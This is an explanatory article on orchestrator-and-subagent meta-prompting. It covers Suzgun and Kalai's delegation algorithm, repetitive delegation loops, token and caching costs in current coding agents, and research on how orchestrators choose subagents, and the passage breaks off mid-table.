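# Orchestrator-and-subagent meta-prompting: how a central model delegates subtasks, and why delegation can stall in repetitive loops

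## What an orchestrator and its subagents are

In orchestrator-and-subagent meta-prompting, one language model runs a task by handing parts of it to others. This central model, the orchestrator, splits the task into subtasks, chooses which model call should handle each, writes the instructions for that call and combines the answers. A subagent is one of those other calls, or a tool behind one, such as a code interpreter. Suzgun and Kalai set out the method in *Meta-Prompting* (January 2024), and coding assistants from several companies now work in much the same way. Papers also call the orchestrator the Meta Model, the meta-LM or the conductor, and subagents experts, agents or workers.

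### Models, prompts and tools

A language model is, to a first approximation, a function from text to text. Suzgun and Kalai write it as $\mathrm{LM}: \mathbb{S} \to \mathbb{S}$, where $\mathbb{S}$ is the set of finite strings. (It isn't quite a function in the mathematician's sense, because most systems pick each next word partly at random. Even with the randomness setting at zero, Suzgun and Kalai got varying answers from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to the same input.)

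The function keeps nothing between calls. If the tenth call should take account of what happened in the ninth, a program has to include that in the tenth call's input. Chatbots usually seem to remember a conversation because a program resends it with every call.

The prompt is the input text. Developers often divide it into a system message, which carries standing instructions, and later messages from a user or other software. Models read and write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the context window is the largest number of tokens a model can handle in one call. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *SemaClaw*, a paper on an open-source agent framework, that reasoning gets worse even before the window is full, as old tool output and abandoned ideas pile up around the instructions that still matter.

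A model that only returns text can't look anything up or run code by itself, so a surrounding program runs tools for it. To make a tool call, the model outputs a request in an agreed format. The program detects the request, runs the tool and adds the result to the model's next prompt. An agent is a model running in a loop of these steps. In a common version, which Zhu and colleagues trace to the 2023 ReAct framework, each cycle has a thought (text about what to do next), an action (the tool call) and an observation (the tool's result). The loop continues until the model's output marks the task as complete or impossible.

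Delegation takes one more step: let the tool be another language model.

### One model at the centre

In Suzgun and Kalai's design, the orchestrator starts with a user's question and a meta-prompt, the fixed instructions on how to delegate. It outputs the name of a subagent, such as "Expert Mathematician", and a brief, the instructions for that one call. The program sends the brief to a fresh copy of the model and adds the reply to the history, the record of the orchestrator's outputs and the subagents' replies. The orchestrator then receives the updated history and outputs either another brief or a final answer. A round is one orchestrator output and the reply it triggers.

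Given a grade-school maths problem in Bengali, GPT-4 in this arrangement typically translated it into English, used a subagent such as the mathematician to solve it, and then sought a separate check of the answer. The meta-prompt contains no instruction to translate.

The same GPT-4 played every part, and only the prompt makes one call the orchestrator and another the mathematician. Suzgun and Kalai's definition of a subagent also covers models with extra training for one job, calculators and Python interpreters. Their main experiments include a Python interpreter.

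Only the orchestrator can call subagents. Subagents cannot communicate with one another, and each receives only its own brief. The brief includes the user's question or another subagent's output only if the orchestrator copies it in. Suzgun and Kalai imposed this restriction to keep communication simple, but they also argue that it helps accuracy. A model tends to stick to its own earlier mistake if the mistake is in its prompt, but a subagent whose brief leaves it out comes to the problem with what they call "fresh eyes". However, the brief has to contain everything the subagent needs, and GPT-4 sometimes left necessary information out.

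A single model working alone has no briefs to write and loses nothing in a handover, but every false start stays in its context. In a fixed pipeline, a programmer decides beforehand which calls happen and in what order (translate, solve, check), and the models only fill in the content. This makes the process predictable and easy to inspect, but the pipeline can't add a step that the programmer didn't foresee. When agents converse as equals, several instances propose answers, read one another's proposals and revise their own, and no instance directs the others. Orchestration is centrally controlled, like a pipeline, but the controller is a language model that decides the sequence as it goes.

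These distinctions are not always clear in practice. Zhu and colleagues describe "pseudo-orchestration", in which a nominal orchestrator does most of the reasoning itself and never really divides the work. They say developers often meet this problem on current frameworks. Their own framework combines a pipeline with an orchestrator. A model first draws up a graph of subtasks and their dependencies, and deterministic code then executes it.

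### Where the method came from

Most of the techniques that orchestrators use existed before 2024. Reynolds and McDonell (2021), in *Prompt Programming for Large Language Models*, experimented with OpenAI's GPT-3 and recommended asking for an answer through a character. For example, a prompt could pose a moral question to Mahatma Gandhi or Ayn Rand instead of spelling out the criteria for the answer. They also wrote prompts that made the model break a problem into components before giving a verdict.

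Their one quantitative test gives reason for caution about personas. On French-to-English translation, a prompt announcing a "masterful French translator" scored 32.9 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with reference translations, against 18.7 for their reproduction of OpenAI's original format. Neither prompt contained worked examples. But a bare layout with only the two language names and colons scored 33.3 on the same model. On a smaller model, the translator prompt beat the bare layout, 26.5 to 23.5. Better wording clearly helped, but it's much less clear how much of the improvement came from the persona.

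Several lines of work developed these ideas in 2022 and 2023:

- Persona prompting. In expert prompting, a model first writes a description of a suitable expert for the question, and then answers with that description in its prompt.
- Task decomposition. Methods such as least-to-most prompting and decomposed prompting turn a hard question into simpler ones and work through them.
- Multi-persona dialogue. In solo-performance prompting, one model proposes a small cast of characters, writes out their discussion, including their criticism of each other's ideas, and then delivers a joint answer.

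Suzgun and Kalai combined the three. Their meta-prompt is the same for every task, from chess problems to sonnets, and the orchestrator chooses the personas, divides the task and decides the order of the calls. Each persona gets its own call and context, whereas solo-performance prompting puts all the personas in a single call. Suzgun and Kalai credit this separation with part of their method's advantage over solo-performance prompting. That is plausible, but the methods differ in other ways, including meta-prompting's central coordinator and access to a Python interpreter, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of separate contexts.

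### Other meanings of "meta-prompting"

Researchers use the word "meta-prompting" in at least three senses. In Suzgun and Kalai's sense, a model writes prompts for other calls during a task.

Zhang, Yuan and Yao (2023), in *Meta Prompting for AI Systems*, use the term for a structural template. Their meta-prompt lays out the steps and the output format for a whole family of problems and contains no worked examples. The template for quadratic equations, for instance, directs the model to identify the coefficients, compute the discriminant $\Delta = b^2 - 4ac$, apply the formula that fits its sign and state the roots. They formalise the idea with category theory. A mapping $\mathcal{M}$ assigns a prompt transformation to each task transformation, and it has to satisfy

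$$\mathcal{M}(g \circ f) = \mathcal{M}(g) \circ \mathcal{M}(f).$$

If a task consists of doing $f$ and then $g$, its prompt transformation is the one for $f$ followed by the one for $g$. Zhang and colleagues add that this is a fact about prompts and doesn't guarantee that the model will answer correctly. A template of this kind works with a single call, so it needs neither an orchestrator nor subagents.

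Other researchers use "meta-prompting" to mean automatic prompt improvement, in which a model writes or refines a prompt before the real work starts. An early case was Reynolds and McDonell's "metaprompt", a seed text from which GPT-3 generated its own prompt for the task. *AI-Driven Scholarly Peer Review via Persistent Workflow Prompting, Meta-Prompting, and Meta-Reasoning* (2025) divides the process into a stage that generates the prompt and a stage that executes it. In Zhang and colleagues' Recursive Meta Prompting, a proposer model suggests an edit to a prompt, a validator checks that the edit is well formed, and the cycle repeats up to a preset maximum. An executor model then uses the finished prompt to solve the task.

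Automatic prompt improvement resembles orchestration in that a model writes prompts for a model. But in Recursive Meta Prompting, the executor runs once, at the end, and its answer never goes back to the proposer, whereas an orchestrator's next brief depends on the reply to the last one. This feedback lets the orchestrator react to surprises but also makes circular exchanges possible.

### Delegation in current products

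As of late 2026, this arrangement is common in commercial software, especially coding agents. The developer Willison (2026) had already written in March that many coding agents supported the subagents pattern.

Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, works this way. Anthropic recommends using a subagent when a side task would fill the main conversation with search results, logs or file contents that nobody will need again. By default the subagent starts with its own empty context window, so it doesn't see the conversation so far or the files that the main model (Claude) has already read. Claude briefs it in a delegation message describing the task, and the subagent replies with a summary of its work. The scale can be much larger than in 2024. *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (Soldani, 2026) puts the maximum at a thousand subagents in a single run.

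OpenAI offers the same thing to developers through its Agents API. In OpenAI's example, the main agent receives notes on two software releases and gives each to a separate subagent. The subagents extract the changes customers will notice and the steps they must take, and the main agent merges the findings into one summary. OpenAI advises developers to use subagents for independent tasks with a clear question and expected result, and to keep short tasks and dependent steps in the main agent.

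The reasons for delegating have shifted somewhat. Suzgun and Kalai emphasised expertise and fresh eyes, while the two companies mostly emphasise keeping clutter out of the main context and doing independent work in parallel.

The products also loosen the 2024 design. Suzgun and Kalai's orchestrator consults one subagent at a time, but by default Claude Code allows 20 to run at once and OpenAI's API allows six. Claude Code's subagents can call their own subagents, up to three layers below the main conversation. One type, called a fork, inherits the whole conversation instead of starting fresh, and in some configurations named agents can message each other directly. Subagents in OpenAI's API share a file system when the developer provides one, so they can exchange information outside the orchestrator's briefs. The strict version, in which subagents see only their briefs, is best thought of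 as the basic case.

Companies also differ in how freely the orchestrator may delegate. According to OpenAI's *Subagents* documentation as of May 2026, its coding agent Codex started subagents only when a user explicitly asked. By September, OpenAI let ChatGPT delegate without being asked at its "Ultra" setting, while most other settings still required a request. In Claude Code, Claude can delegate unprompted whenever a task matches a subagent's description.

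### Freedom never to finish

Free delegation has no natural end point. The orchestrator may call any subagent any number of times with any brief, so it may repeatedly ask the same subagent the same question. The surrounding program can stop the process after a set number of rounds, but a run stopped this way has not finished the task.

Suzgun and Kalai try to limit repetition in their meta-prompt by telling the orchestrator to "refrain from repeating the very same questions to experts" and to aim for a final answer "within 15 rounds or fewer". But they also require a consultation before any final answer, recommend confirmation from two independent experts, and call for a new expert whenever anyone finds a mistake. These instructions are sensible, but each gives the orchestrator a reason for another round. A request in a prompt also does not bind the model. Soldani makes this point about Claude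 Code, distinguishing written instructions, which are only preferences, from rules that the software enforces, which are controls.

The limits enforced in current products mostly address problems other than repetitive delegation. Anthropic caps how many subagents run at once and how deeply they nest, but not the total number over a session. A cap on simultaneous calls doesn't stop an orchestrator from making one pointless call after another. OpenAI warns Codex users that deeper nesting can turn a broad instruction to delegate into "repeated fan-out", where subagents spawn more subagents at growing cost.

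A stall is a series of rounds that brings the task no closer to completion. If the same or nearly the same exchanges keep recurring, the stall is a repetitive loop. For example, an orchestrator might ask for a review, get back an objection, ask for a correction, and then ask for another review that raises the first objection again. Each call would look reasonable in isolation. But an orchestrator that can call any subagent, with its own output determining how often, can go on like this without ever returning an answer.

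## The delegation loop, step by step

Suzgun and Kalai present the procedure as Algorithm 1, thirteen lines of pseudocode for the program that surrounds the model. The program does little more than pass text back and forth. It doesn't make plans or judge answers, so any coordination has to come from the orchestrator's outputs.

### Algorithm 1

The inputs are the user's question $x$, the language model $\mathrm{LM}$, a fixed error message and the maximum number of rounds $T$. The program also uses three templates and two extractors, which are functions from text to text. A template wraps a piece of text in standard wording. An extractor returns the first passage between agreed markers in a piece of text, or the empty string $\emptyset$ if there isn't one.

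Line 1 creates the history by combining the question with the orchestrator's initial instructions:

$$\mathcal{H}_1 = t_{\text{init}}(x)$$

The program then repeats the following for $t = 1, 2, \ldots, T$:

- Line 3 sends the whole history to the model and gets back the orchestrator's output, $y_t = \mathrm{LM}(\mathcal{H}_t)$.
- Line 4 applies the extractor $e_{\text{exp}}$ to $y_t$ to look for a brief. If there is one, lines 5 and 6 wrap it in the template $t_{\text{exp}}$ and send it to the model as a new prompt. The subagent's reply is $z_t$. Line 7 adds $z_t$ to the history, along with some standard instructions from the template $t_{\text{mid}}$, and the next round begins.
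- If there is no brief, line 8 applies the other extractor, $e_{\text{ret}}$, to look for a final answer. If there is one, line 9 returns it and the run ends.
- If $y_t$ contains neither a brief nor a final answer, line 11 adds the error message to the history and the next round begins.

As printed, line 7 adds only the subagent's reply. But Suzgun and Kalai's description and their diagram of a sample history both include the orchestrator's own output as well, so the line should presumably be

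$$\mathcal{H}_{t+1} = \mathcal{H}_t \oplus y_t \oplus t_{\text{mid}}(z_t),$$

where $\oplus$ joins strings end to end. This matters more than it might seem. Without $y_t$, the orchestrator would reread a list of replies with no record of the questions behind them, and it would have little chance of following an instruction not to ask the same thing twice. Line 11 has the same gap: read literally, it shows the orchestrator an error message without the output that caused it.

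The pseudocode also simplifies the Python interpreter. Line 6 only calls the model, but when the subagent is Expert Python, the system also has to run the code. Suzgun and Kalai recommend using a secure sandbox for this.

### What the loop does and doesn't check

Line 4 comes before line 8, so a call takes precedence over a final answer. If the orchestrator writes a correctly marked answer and asks an expert to confirm it in the same output, the program runs the confirmation and doesn't return the answer. To finish, the orchestrator has to give the answer again in a later round, without a brief. This is a sensible default because it stops the program from returning an answer before its check has come back. But an orchestrator that attaches a request to every answer will never finish, however good the answers are.

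Nothing in the loop tests for progress. The two extractors check only the format, and no line compares $y_t$ with earlier outputs or $z_t$ with earlier replies. If the orchestrator sends the same brief ten times, the program runs it ten times. Every formatting mistake produces the same fixed error message, even when the orchestrator keeps repeating the mistake.

The cap ends every run after at most $2T$ model calls. If round $T$ finishes without an answer, the loop stops and the pseudocode doesn't define a return value, so whoever implements the algorithm has to choose one. The program could return nothing, return the last thing in the history that looks like an answer, or make one extra call that permits only a final answer. These choices could give different accuracy figures for the same set of runs.

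$T$ is also separate from the 15 rounds that the meta-prompt mentions. The pseudocode never adds $T$ or the current round number to the history. The template $t_{\text{mid}}$ takes only the subagent's reply, so its standard wording is the same in round 14 as in round 2. To stay within a limit of 15, the orchestrator would have to count the exchanges in its own history.

### The rules in the meta-prompt

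Only a few of the meta-prompt's rules correspond to anything in the program.

| Rule in the meta-prompt | What the program does about it |
|---|---|
| Consult one expert at a time | Enforces it: the extractor returns only the first brief, and the loop waits for the reply |
| Include all the necessary information in every call | Sends the subagent nothing but the wrapped brief, without checking that the brief is complete |
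| Consult an expert for confirmation before answering | Nothing: it returns any correctly marked answer, even in round 1 |
| Ideally, obtain or verify the solution with two independent experts | Nothing |
| Aim to answer within 15 rounds or fewer | Nothing about 15: it stops after $T$ rounds |
| Don't repeat the same questions | Nothing |
| Put the final answer in the set format | Enforces it: an unmarked answer with no brief triggers the error message |

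As a side effect of the first of these, if the orchestrator writes two briefs in one output, the program drops the second. The orchestrator gets one reply and no notice that the other expert never received its brief.

Some of the unenforced rules would be easy to enforce. A counter could block any final answer until at least one subagent had replied, and comparing strings would catch an exact repeat. It's much harder for a program to check whether a brief is complete, or whether a question is the old one in new words. Independence is also hard to ensure. Both experts in these experiments are GPT-4, so they can agree because they share the same weaknesses, even if neither brief mentions the other expert.

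Although the confirmation rule is only a request, GPT-4 seems to have mostly followed it. Suzgun and Kalai report that, across their tasks, it consistently consulted an expert before answering. On checkmate problems, an Expert Chess Player proposed a move and an Expert Chess Analyst checked it. On sonnets, an Expert Poet wrote a draft and a reviewer or essayist checked the rhyme scheme. But the program has no way to handle runs in which the orchestrator doesn't comply.

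### A run on the Game of 24

The Game of 24 provides four numbers and asks for an arithmetic expression that uses each of them exactly once and equals 24. Suzgun and Kalai summarise a run on 6, 11, 12 and 13 in six steps:

1. The orchestrator proposes consulting experts in mathematics, problem-solving and Python programming, with a further expert for review if needed.
2. One expert offers a solution and a second expert finds that it's wrong. The orchestrator then suggests writing a program to find a valid one.
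3. A programming expert writes the program.
4. Another programming expert finds an error in the script, fixes it and runs the new version.
5. A mathematics expert verifies the solution that the program found.
6. The orchestrator returns this solution as its final answer.

One solution is

$$6 \times (13 - 11) + 12 = 24.$$

A first attempt might fail by starting with $11 + 13$, which is already 24, because 6 and 12 are still unused and can't be included without changing the total. Checking an expression is far easier than finding one, since it only requires doing three operations and confirming that each number appears once. This suits a method that keeps handing proposed solutions to fresh reviewers.

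The six steps don't correspond exactly to rounds of Algorithm 1. A plan with no brief or answer would trigger the error message, so the plan in step 1 presumably shares an output with the first brief. Step 2 takes two rounds because it involves two experts, and steps 3, 4 and 5 take one each. Counting the final answer, the orchestrator produces six outputs and the subagents produce five replies. The puzzle therefore takes eleven model calls, compared with one for standard prompting.

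The briefs also have to include a lot of information from earlier steps. The second programmer needs the script to find the error, and needs the four numbers and the rule that each must be used once to check whether the script solves the right problem.

In this run, each reply gives the orchestrator something new: a wrong solution ruled out, then a script, then a corrected script, then a candidate that checks out. The important decision comes in step 2, when the orchestrator switches from guessing to searching. It could instead have kept asking mathematicians for more guesses, and Algorithm 1 would have processed that run the same way, up to round $T$.

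### How many rounds runs took

In the experiments with a Python expert, Suzgun and Kalai report an average of 3.31 rounds to reach a solution on Word Sorting and 3.48 on Checkmate-in-One. The Game of 24 and a multi-step arithmetic task each averaged about 3.5, and Python Programming Puzzles averaged 6.07.

The lower figures are close to the minimum that the rules allow. If the final output counts as a round, as it does in the pseudocode, a run with one call to solve the problem and one to confirm the solution takes three rounds. Confirming with two experts takes four. So on most of these tasks, the typical run probably did little beyond following the meta-prompt's instructions. The Game of 24 example took six rounds, which was long for its task.

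However, these averages are of little use for detecting stalls, because they could include a small number of very long runs. The checkmate task had 250 problems, and the average would be exactly 3.48 rounds if, hypothetically, 240 problems took three rounds each and ten took 15. An average number of rounds "to reach a solution" may also leave out runs that never reached one.

Some runs ended with the orchestrator giving up. Out of 100 Game of 24 puzzles, it reported that there was no solution, or that it couldn't find one, 9 times with the Python expert and 15 times without. With standard prompting, the model did so only twice. Every puzzle had a solution, so these runs failed, but the program treats such a report like any other final answer and ends the loop. Suzgun and Kalai argue that admitting failure is better than giving an incorrect solution. It is also better than spending the remaining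 rounds repeating the same attempts.

### What it costs to reread the history

The orchestrator receives the entire history in every round, so long runs cost more than their number of rounds suggests. Let the starting prompt be $h$ tokens long, and let each round add $m$ tokens, counting both the orchestrator's output and the subagent's reply. In round $t$, the orchestrator reads

$$h + (t-1)m$$

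tokens. If the run uses all $T$ rounds, the total is

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \bigl[h + (t-1)m\bigr] = Th + \frac{mT(T-1)}{2}.$$

The first term grows in proportion to the number of rounds, and the second roughly with its square. If $h = 1{,}000$, which is about right for the 2024 meta-prompt and a short question, and $m = 800$, five rounds require reading $5{,}000 + 8{,}000 = 13{,}000$ tokens. Fifteen rounds require reading $15{,}000 + 84{,}000 = 99{,}000$ tokens, more than seven times as many.

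The formula leaves out the models' output tokens and the subagents' input tokens. The subagents' input grows much more slowly because each subagent starts with only its own brief. If briefs stay about the same length, doubling the number of calls only doubles that input.

At this scale, cost is a bigger concern than filling the context window. The history is 12,200 tokens long by round 15, and Suzgun and Kalai used a version of GPT-4 with a window of about 32,000 tokens, which would take roughly 40 rounds to fill at 800 tokens a round. They list the cost of many calls and long histories among the method's main limitations, and suggest that the orchestrator could summarise its history before going on.

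Smaller replies also help. In an example from Anthropic's *Building multi-agent systems*, a subagent processes a customer's full order history and returns only the 50 to 100 tokens the main agent needs. If smaller replies cut $m$ from 800 to 200, fifteen rounds would require 36,000 tokens of reading instead of 99,000.

### How caching changes the cost

Model providers now charge much less for text that a model has recently processed. According to OpenAI, a model computes intermediate states for each token it reads, and prompt caching saves these states for the beginning of a prompt. The model can reuse them if a later prompt begins with exactly the same text. The delegation loop is well suited to caching because each round's prompt is the previous one with new text added at the end.

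OpenAI and Anthropic both charge 1.25 times the normal input price to write text to the cache at the default lifetime. OpenAI charges 0.1 times the normal price to read it back on most of its recent models and 0.05 times on GPT-6.2 Astra. Anthropic's *Prompt caching* lists a standard read rate of 0.1 times for Claude models, with lower rates of 0.05 for Claude Opus 5.5 and 0.025 for Claude Fable 5.2.

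With caching, the orchestrator's prompts write each part of the history once and read it back in every later round. Over $T$ rounds, they write $h + (T-1)m$ tokens and read back

$$(T-1)h + \frac{m(T-1)(T-2)}{2}.$$

For the same $h$ and $m$ as before, the cost works out as follows, in units of one input token at full price:

| Rounds | Without caching | Cached reads at 0.1 | Cached reads at 0.025 |
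|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 5 | 13,000 | 6,130 | 5,470 |
| 15 | 99,000 | 23,930 | 17,420 |
| 50 | 1,030,000 | 149,230 | 74,995 |

These figures assume that the cache is intact in every round and that the first prompt is long enough to cache. A 1,000-token prompt is long enough for Anthropic's newest models, where the minimum is 512 tokens, but it is just under OpenAI's minimum of 1,024, so caching on OpenAI's models would start in round 2.

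Caching removes most of the penalty for a long run up to 15 rounds, but the squared term eventually catches up. At 50 rounds and a read rate of 0.1, cached reads make up about two thirds of the total. *expensively quadratic*, a post by exe.dev, the company behind the coding agent Shelley, describes an ordinary coding conversation that cost $12.93. Cached reads made up half the running cost when the conversation reached 27,500 tokens, and 87% by the end. That was a single agent calling tools, also at a read rate of 0.1, but the program resends a growing history in the same way. After looking at a sample of 250 conversations, exe.dev also notes that the cost depends on the number of tokens times the number of calls, rather than the number of tokens squared. A conversation that reaches a given length in many small steps therefore costs more than one that gets there in a few large ones.

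Delegation can also interfere with caching. Anthropic's cache lasts five minutes by default, measured from the start of the request that last wrote or read it. If a subagent works for ten minutes before replying, the orchestrator's cached history will have expired, and the user pays to write all of it again in the next round. Anthropic offers a one-hour cache, with writes at twice the normal input price, and OpenAI's default is at least 30 minutes. Summarising the history, as Suzgun and Kalai suggested, can also prevent cache reuse because it changes the text that the cache has to match. OpenAI notes that summarising can still save money if the summary is short enough.

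Caching makes a stalled run cheaper but no more likely to end. OpenAI says that caching has no effect on how the model generates its output, so a repetitive history affects the orchestrator in the same way whether or not it is cached.

### Parallel calls

Algorithm 1 can't run subagents in parallel, since it extracts one brief and waits for one reply. Suzgun and Kalai name this as a limitation and propose calling several experts at once as a later improvement. Current products do this, and it reduces the reading as well as the waiting. If the orchestrator sends out $k$ briefs in each round, it rereads the history once for every $k$ replies. Take the 15 rounds from before, but group the calls in threes. That leaves five rounds, each adding 2,400 tokens, and the orchestrator reads

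$$5 \times 1{,}000 + 2{,}400 \times \frac{5 \times 4}{2} = 29{,}000$$

tokens rather than 99,000.

However, the calls in a group can't depend on one another, so little of the Game of 24 run would qualify. The reviewer needs the proposed solution, the second programmer needs the first programmer's script, and the last check needs the result of running it. The orchestrator could have asked three mathematicians for solutions at the start, but it couldn't have run most of the later calls in parallel. OpenAI recommends parallel subagents for exploration, but advises against them where they would compete to change the same resource.

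Anthropic's *Multi-agent coordination patterns* warns that subagents run one after another unless a developer explicitly arranges for them to run in parallel. Running them sequentially incurs the token costs of several agents without any gain in speed. Simultaneous calls, however, can miss the cache. On Anthropic's models, a cache entry becomes available only once the first response has started, so if ten subagents start at the same moment with the same long instructions, those instructions are billed at full price ten times. Starting one subagent slightly earlier, so that its response has begun before the other nine start, avoids most of this cost.

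A more drastic change is to take the orchestrator out of the intermediate steps. In Anthropic's "dynamic workflows", Claude writes a program that runs the agents and passes results directly from one to the next. The orchestrator doesn't have to reread these exchanges because they stay out of the main history. But it also can't choose each brief in response to the last reply, unless it wrote that choice into the program beforehand. With ordinary subagents on the same platform, the main agent still decides what happens next, and it can send follow-up messages to a subagent that has already replied. The 2024 meta-prompt included a warning to the orchestrator that experts have no memory, but on this platform a subagent's thread stays open until someone archives it, so a follow-up question doesn't need to repeat earlier messages.

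## How the orchestrator chooses subagents and writes their instructions

Each time it delegates, the orchestrator decides which part of the task to hand over, which subagent should get it and what the instructions should contain. In Suzgun and Kalai's system, it expresses all three decisions in a single output, which consists of an expert's name, a colon and the instructions in triple quotes. The program runs this output without checking whether the task was split well, the expert is suitable or the instructions are complete.

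### Splitting the task

In their 2024 meta-prompt, Suzgun and Kalai tell the orchestrator to break complex problems into smaller, solvable tasks "if needed" but say very little else about decomposition. Their sample brief is a better guide. It is a request to a mathematician for the distance between the points (−2, 5) and (3, 7). The brief includes everything needed to find the answer, $\sqrt{29}$, which takes a few seconds to check.

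Most good subtasks are like this because of how the delegation loop works. A subtask should be self-contained because the subagent sees only its brief. It should be checkable because the orchestrator has to decide whether to rely on the reply, ideally without redoing the work. It should be small enough for one brief because the more background it needs, the more the orchestrator might leave out. *SwarmBench* (2026), a test of how well models direct groups of helpers, uses the similar standard that a delegated task should be "concrete, bounded, and actionable". Its list of common faults includes vague roles such as "check this" and helpers with overlapping responsibilities.

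Some tasks are easy to split into subtasks. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (June 2025) gives the example of finding every board member of the information technology companies in the S&P 500. Each company can be searched separately because no search needs the result of another.

Splitting a task too finely increases the risk of losing information, because some can be lost at every handover. Suppose, for illustration, that each handover independently has a 95% chance of preserving everything important. The information would then survive three handovers about 86% of the time, and ten handovers about 60% of the time.

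Dependent subtasks also need an order, which can be found by drawing an arrow from subtask A to subtask B whenever B needs A's output. A subtask can start once all the subtasks pointing to it have finished. The number of subtasks in the longest chain is the minimum number of stages, however many subagents are available. For example, a comparison of two companies' profit margins might have four subtasks: look up one company's accounts, look up the other's, calculate the margins and check the calculation. The two lookups can run at the same time, so this takes three stages. If the arrows form a circle, no order works, and the orchestrator has to merge the subtasks or divide the task differently.

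In the 2024 design, the orchestrator doesn't have to write this graph down, because it works out each step from the history. Zhu and colleagues, whose framework starts from such a graph, argue that the graph makes the process easier to follow and keeps failures local. If a lookup fails, the graph shows which later subtasks it affects. But a graph drawn at the start can reflect only the information available then, so it may need to be redrawn after an unexpected reply.

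### Inventing an expert

When the same model plays every role, choosing a subagent mostly means writing a persona. The experts that GPT-4 invented in 2024 depended on the task and on whether it had a Python interpreter. With the interpreter, it relied heavily on Expert Python for the Game of 24 and Word Sorting. For Python Programming Puzzles, it also called Expert Mathematician and Python programmers of several levels. Without the interpreter, it chose more varied experts, including Expert Poet and Expert Literary Critic for sonnets.

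Its choices for Geometric Shapes were less convincing. This task gives the model an SVG path, which is a line of drawing commands, and asks what shape it draws. In the path

$$\texttt{M 0,0 L 4,0 L 4,2 L 0,2 Z}$$

the commands move to a corner, draw three straight lines and close the outline, making a rectangle. Without the interpreter, GPT-4 mostly called graphic designers and geometers. Suzgun and Kalai say this may have been a poor choice and that an expert in SVG might have suited the task better. They had also expected GPT-4 to identify the shapes by writing and running code when it had the interpreter, but it didn't.

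An SVG expert might not have fixed the problem. Meta-prompting scored 58.4% on this task without Python and 59.2% with it, compared with 56.8% for standard prompting. Two versions of expert prompting, which also give the model a persona, scored 55.2% and 53.6%. Adding "Let's think step by step" to the question scored 69.2%. All the experts were GPT-4, so a new job title couldn't add any knowledge of SVG. At best it could steer the model towards a suitable procedure, which the brief could do directly by asking it to list the corners, count the sides and compare their lengths.

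Developers don't have to leave the whole cast to the orchestrator. A meta-prompt can name required agents, which the orchestrator must always call.

### Choosing from a list

When the subagents already exist, the orchestrator chooses among them by name or description. The simplest approach is to put every description in its prompt. Jia, Luo and colleagues (2024) argue in *AgentStore* that this becomes impractical as the pool grows, because the descriptions take up too much context. Retraining the whole orchestrator whenever someone adds an agent would be too expensive.

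AgentStore is a platform for automating computer tasks, with a pool of over 20 specialised agents. To add one, a developer fills in a form covering what the agent can do, its limitations, the applications it works with and some sample tasks. The orchestrator is a model that can read screenshots as well as text, and its vocabulary has one extra token for each agent. It picks its next token with probabilities

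$$P(t_i \mid t_{<i}) = \mathrm{softmax}\bigl([W_{\mathcal{V}}; W_{\mathcal{A}}] \cdot h_{i-1}\bigr).$$

Here $h_{i-1}$ is the model's internal state after reading the text so far, $W_{\mathcal{V}}$ has a row for each ordinary token, and $W_{\mathcal{A}}$ has a row for each agent. Multiplying these matrices by $h_{i-1}$ gives each ordinary token and each agent a score. Softmax turns all the scores into a single set of probabilities, which the model uses to select either an ordinary token or an agent as its next output.

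If one agent can do the whole task, the orchestrator works as a router. When the most probable next token is an agent token, the model stops generating text and the program runs that agent. If the task needs several agents, the program takes the $K$ agent tokens with the highest probabilities and puts only those agents' documents in a new prompt. The orchestrator then divides the task among those agents. Because the prompt doesn't cover the whole pool, it has room for detailed documentation.

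Adding an agent requires training only its row in $W_{\mathcal{A}}$. The orchestrator generates extra sample tasks from the developer's form, and a filter discards those too similar or too unrelated to existing samples.

AgentStore completed 23.85% of the 369 tasks in OSWorld, a benchmark that uses real desktop and web applications, compared with 11.21% for the previous best system. But AgentStore had new specialised agents as well as a new way of choosing among them, so this comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from better selection.

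*DecisionBench* (Gao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured selection more directly. Eleven models from seven companies took turns as orchestrator and could delegate to the others by name. For each delegation, the researchers used fixed rules to identify the main skill involved, then checked whether the orchestrator had picked the model with the best record on that skill in earlier test tasks.

| What the orchestrator could find out about the other models | Picked the best-suited model |
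|---|---:|
| Names only | 14.2% |
| Summary of company claims and public leaderboards, in the prompt | 7.5% |
| Summaries written by two judge models, in the prompt | 15.5% |
| Pass rates and costs from the earlier tasks, in the prompt | 20.8% |
| The same pass rates and costs, available only through a lookup tool | 29.5% |

Choosing at random among ten other models would be right about 10% of the time, so names alone were only slightly better than guessing. The summary of company claims and leaderboards was worse than no description. The orchestrators with descriptions in their prompts also had the lookup tool, so the difference between the last two rows comes from the preloaded text. That text seems to have made their choices worse, perhaps because they were less likely to look anything up.

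However, better choices made no detectable difference to the final scores. One likely reason is that delegation was rare. When given only names, the orchestrators delegated 0.41 times per task on GAIA, a benchmark of general assistant questions, and 0.02 times per task on customer-service conversations. The measure of which model is "best suited" is also noisy. For example, Claude Opus 4.7's rating for following a company's policies came from 11 tasks. Gao and colleagues estimate that perfect delegation would add 15 to 31 percentage points to the scores, but they present this as an optimistic upper limit.

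Descriptions based on observed behaviour still seem worth the effort. *ToolOrchestra* (Su, Diao and colleagues, 2025) runs each candidate model on ten sample tasks, then has another model summarise how it did. The resulting description of Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, lists strong mathematics, uneven chemistry and occasional mistakes in function-call parameters. Anthropic had a model try out a flawed tool dozens of times and rewrite the tool's description. Later agents using the new description completed tasks in 40% less time.

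### Bias towards relatives and strong models

Orchestrators that can choose among several models often rely on one or two of them. Su and colleagues ran a pilot on 300 problems from Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of very difficult academic questions. The orchestrator could call GPT-5, the smaller GPT-5-mini and two Qwen models, and its instructions were to get the best results at the lowest cost. When GPT-5 was the orchestrator, it chose GPT-5 or GPT-5-mini in 98% of cases. When the small model Qwen3-8B was the orchestrator, it chose GPT-5 in 73% of cases.

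Su and colleagues describe two biases: overusing models related to the orchestrator, and defaulting to the strongest model regardless of cost. Qwen3-8B's choices fit the second bias, since it passed over two related models for a stronger, unrelated one. GPT-5's choices are harder to interpret because the models related to it were probably also the best on the list.

Their main experiment had a larger pool and is more informative. It covered Humanity's Last Exam, a test of answering questions from several documents (FRAMES) and a test of customer-service conversations ($\tau^2$-Bench). These are the average numbers of calls per task to four of the available models:

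| Orchestrator | GPT-5 | GPT-5-mini | Qwen3-32B | Llama-3.3-70B |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5 | 2.7 | 5.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
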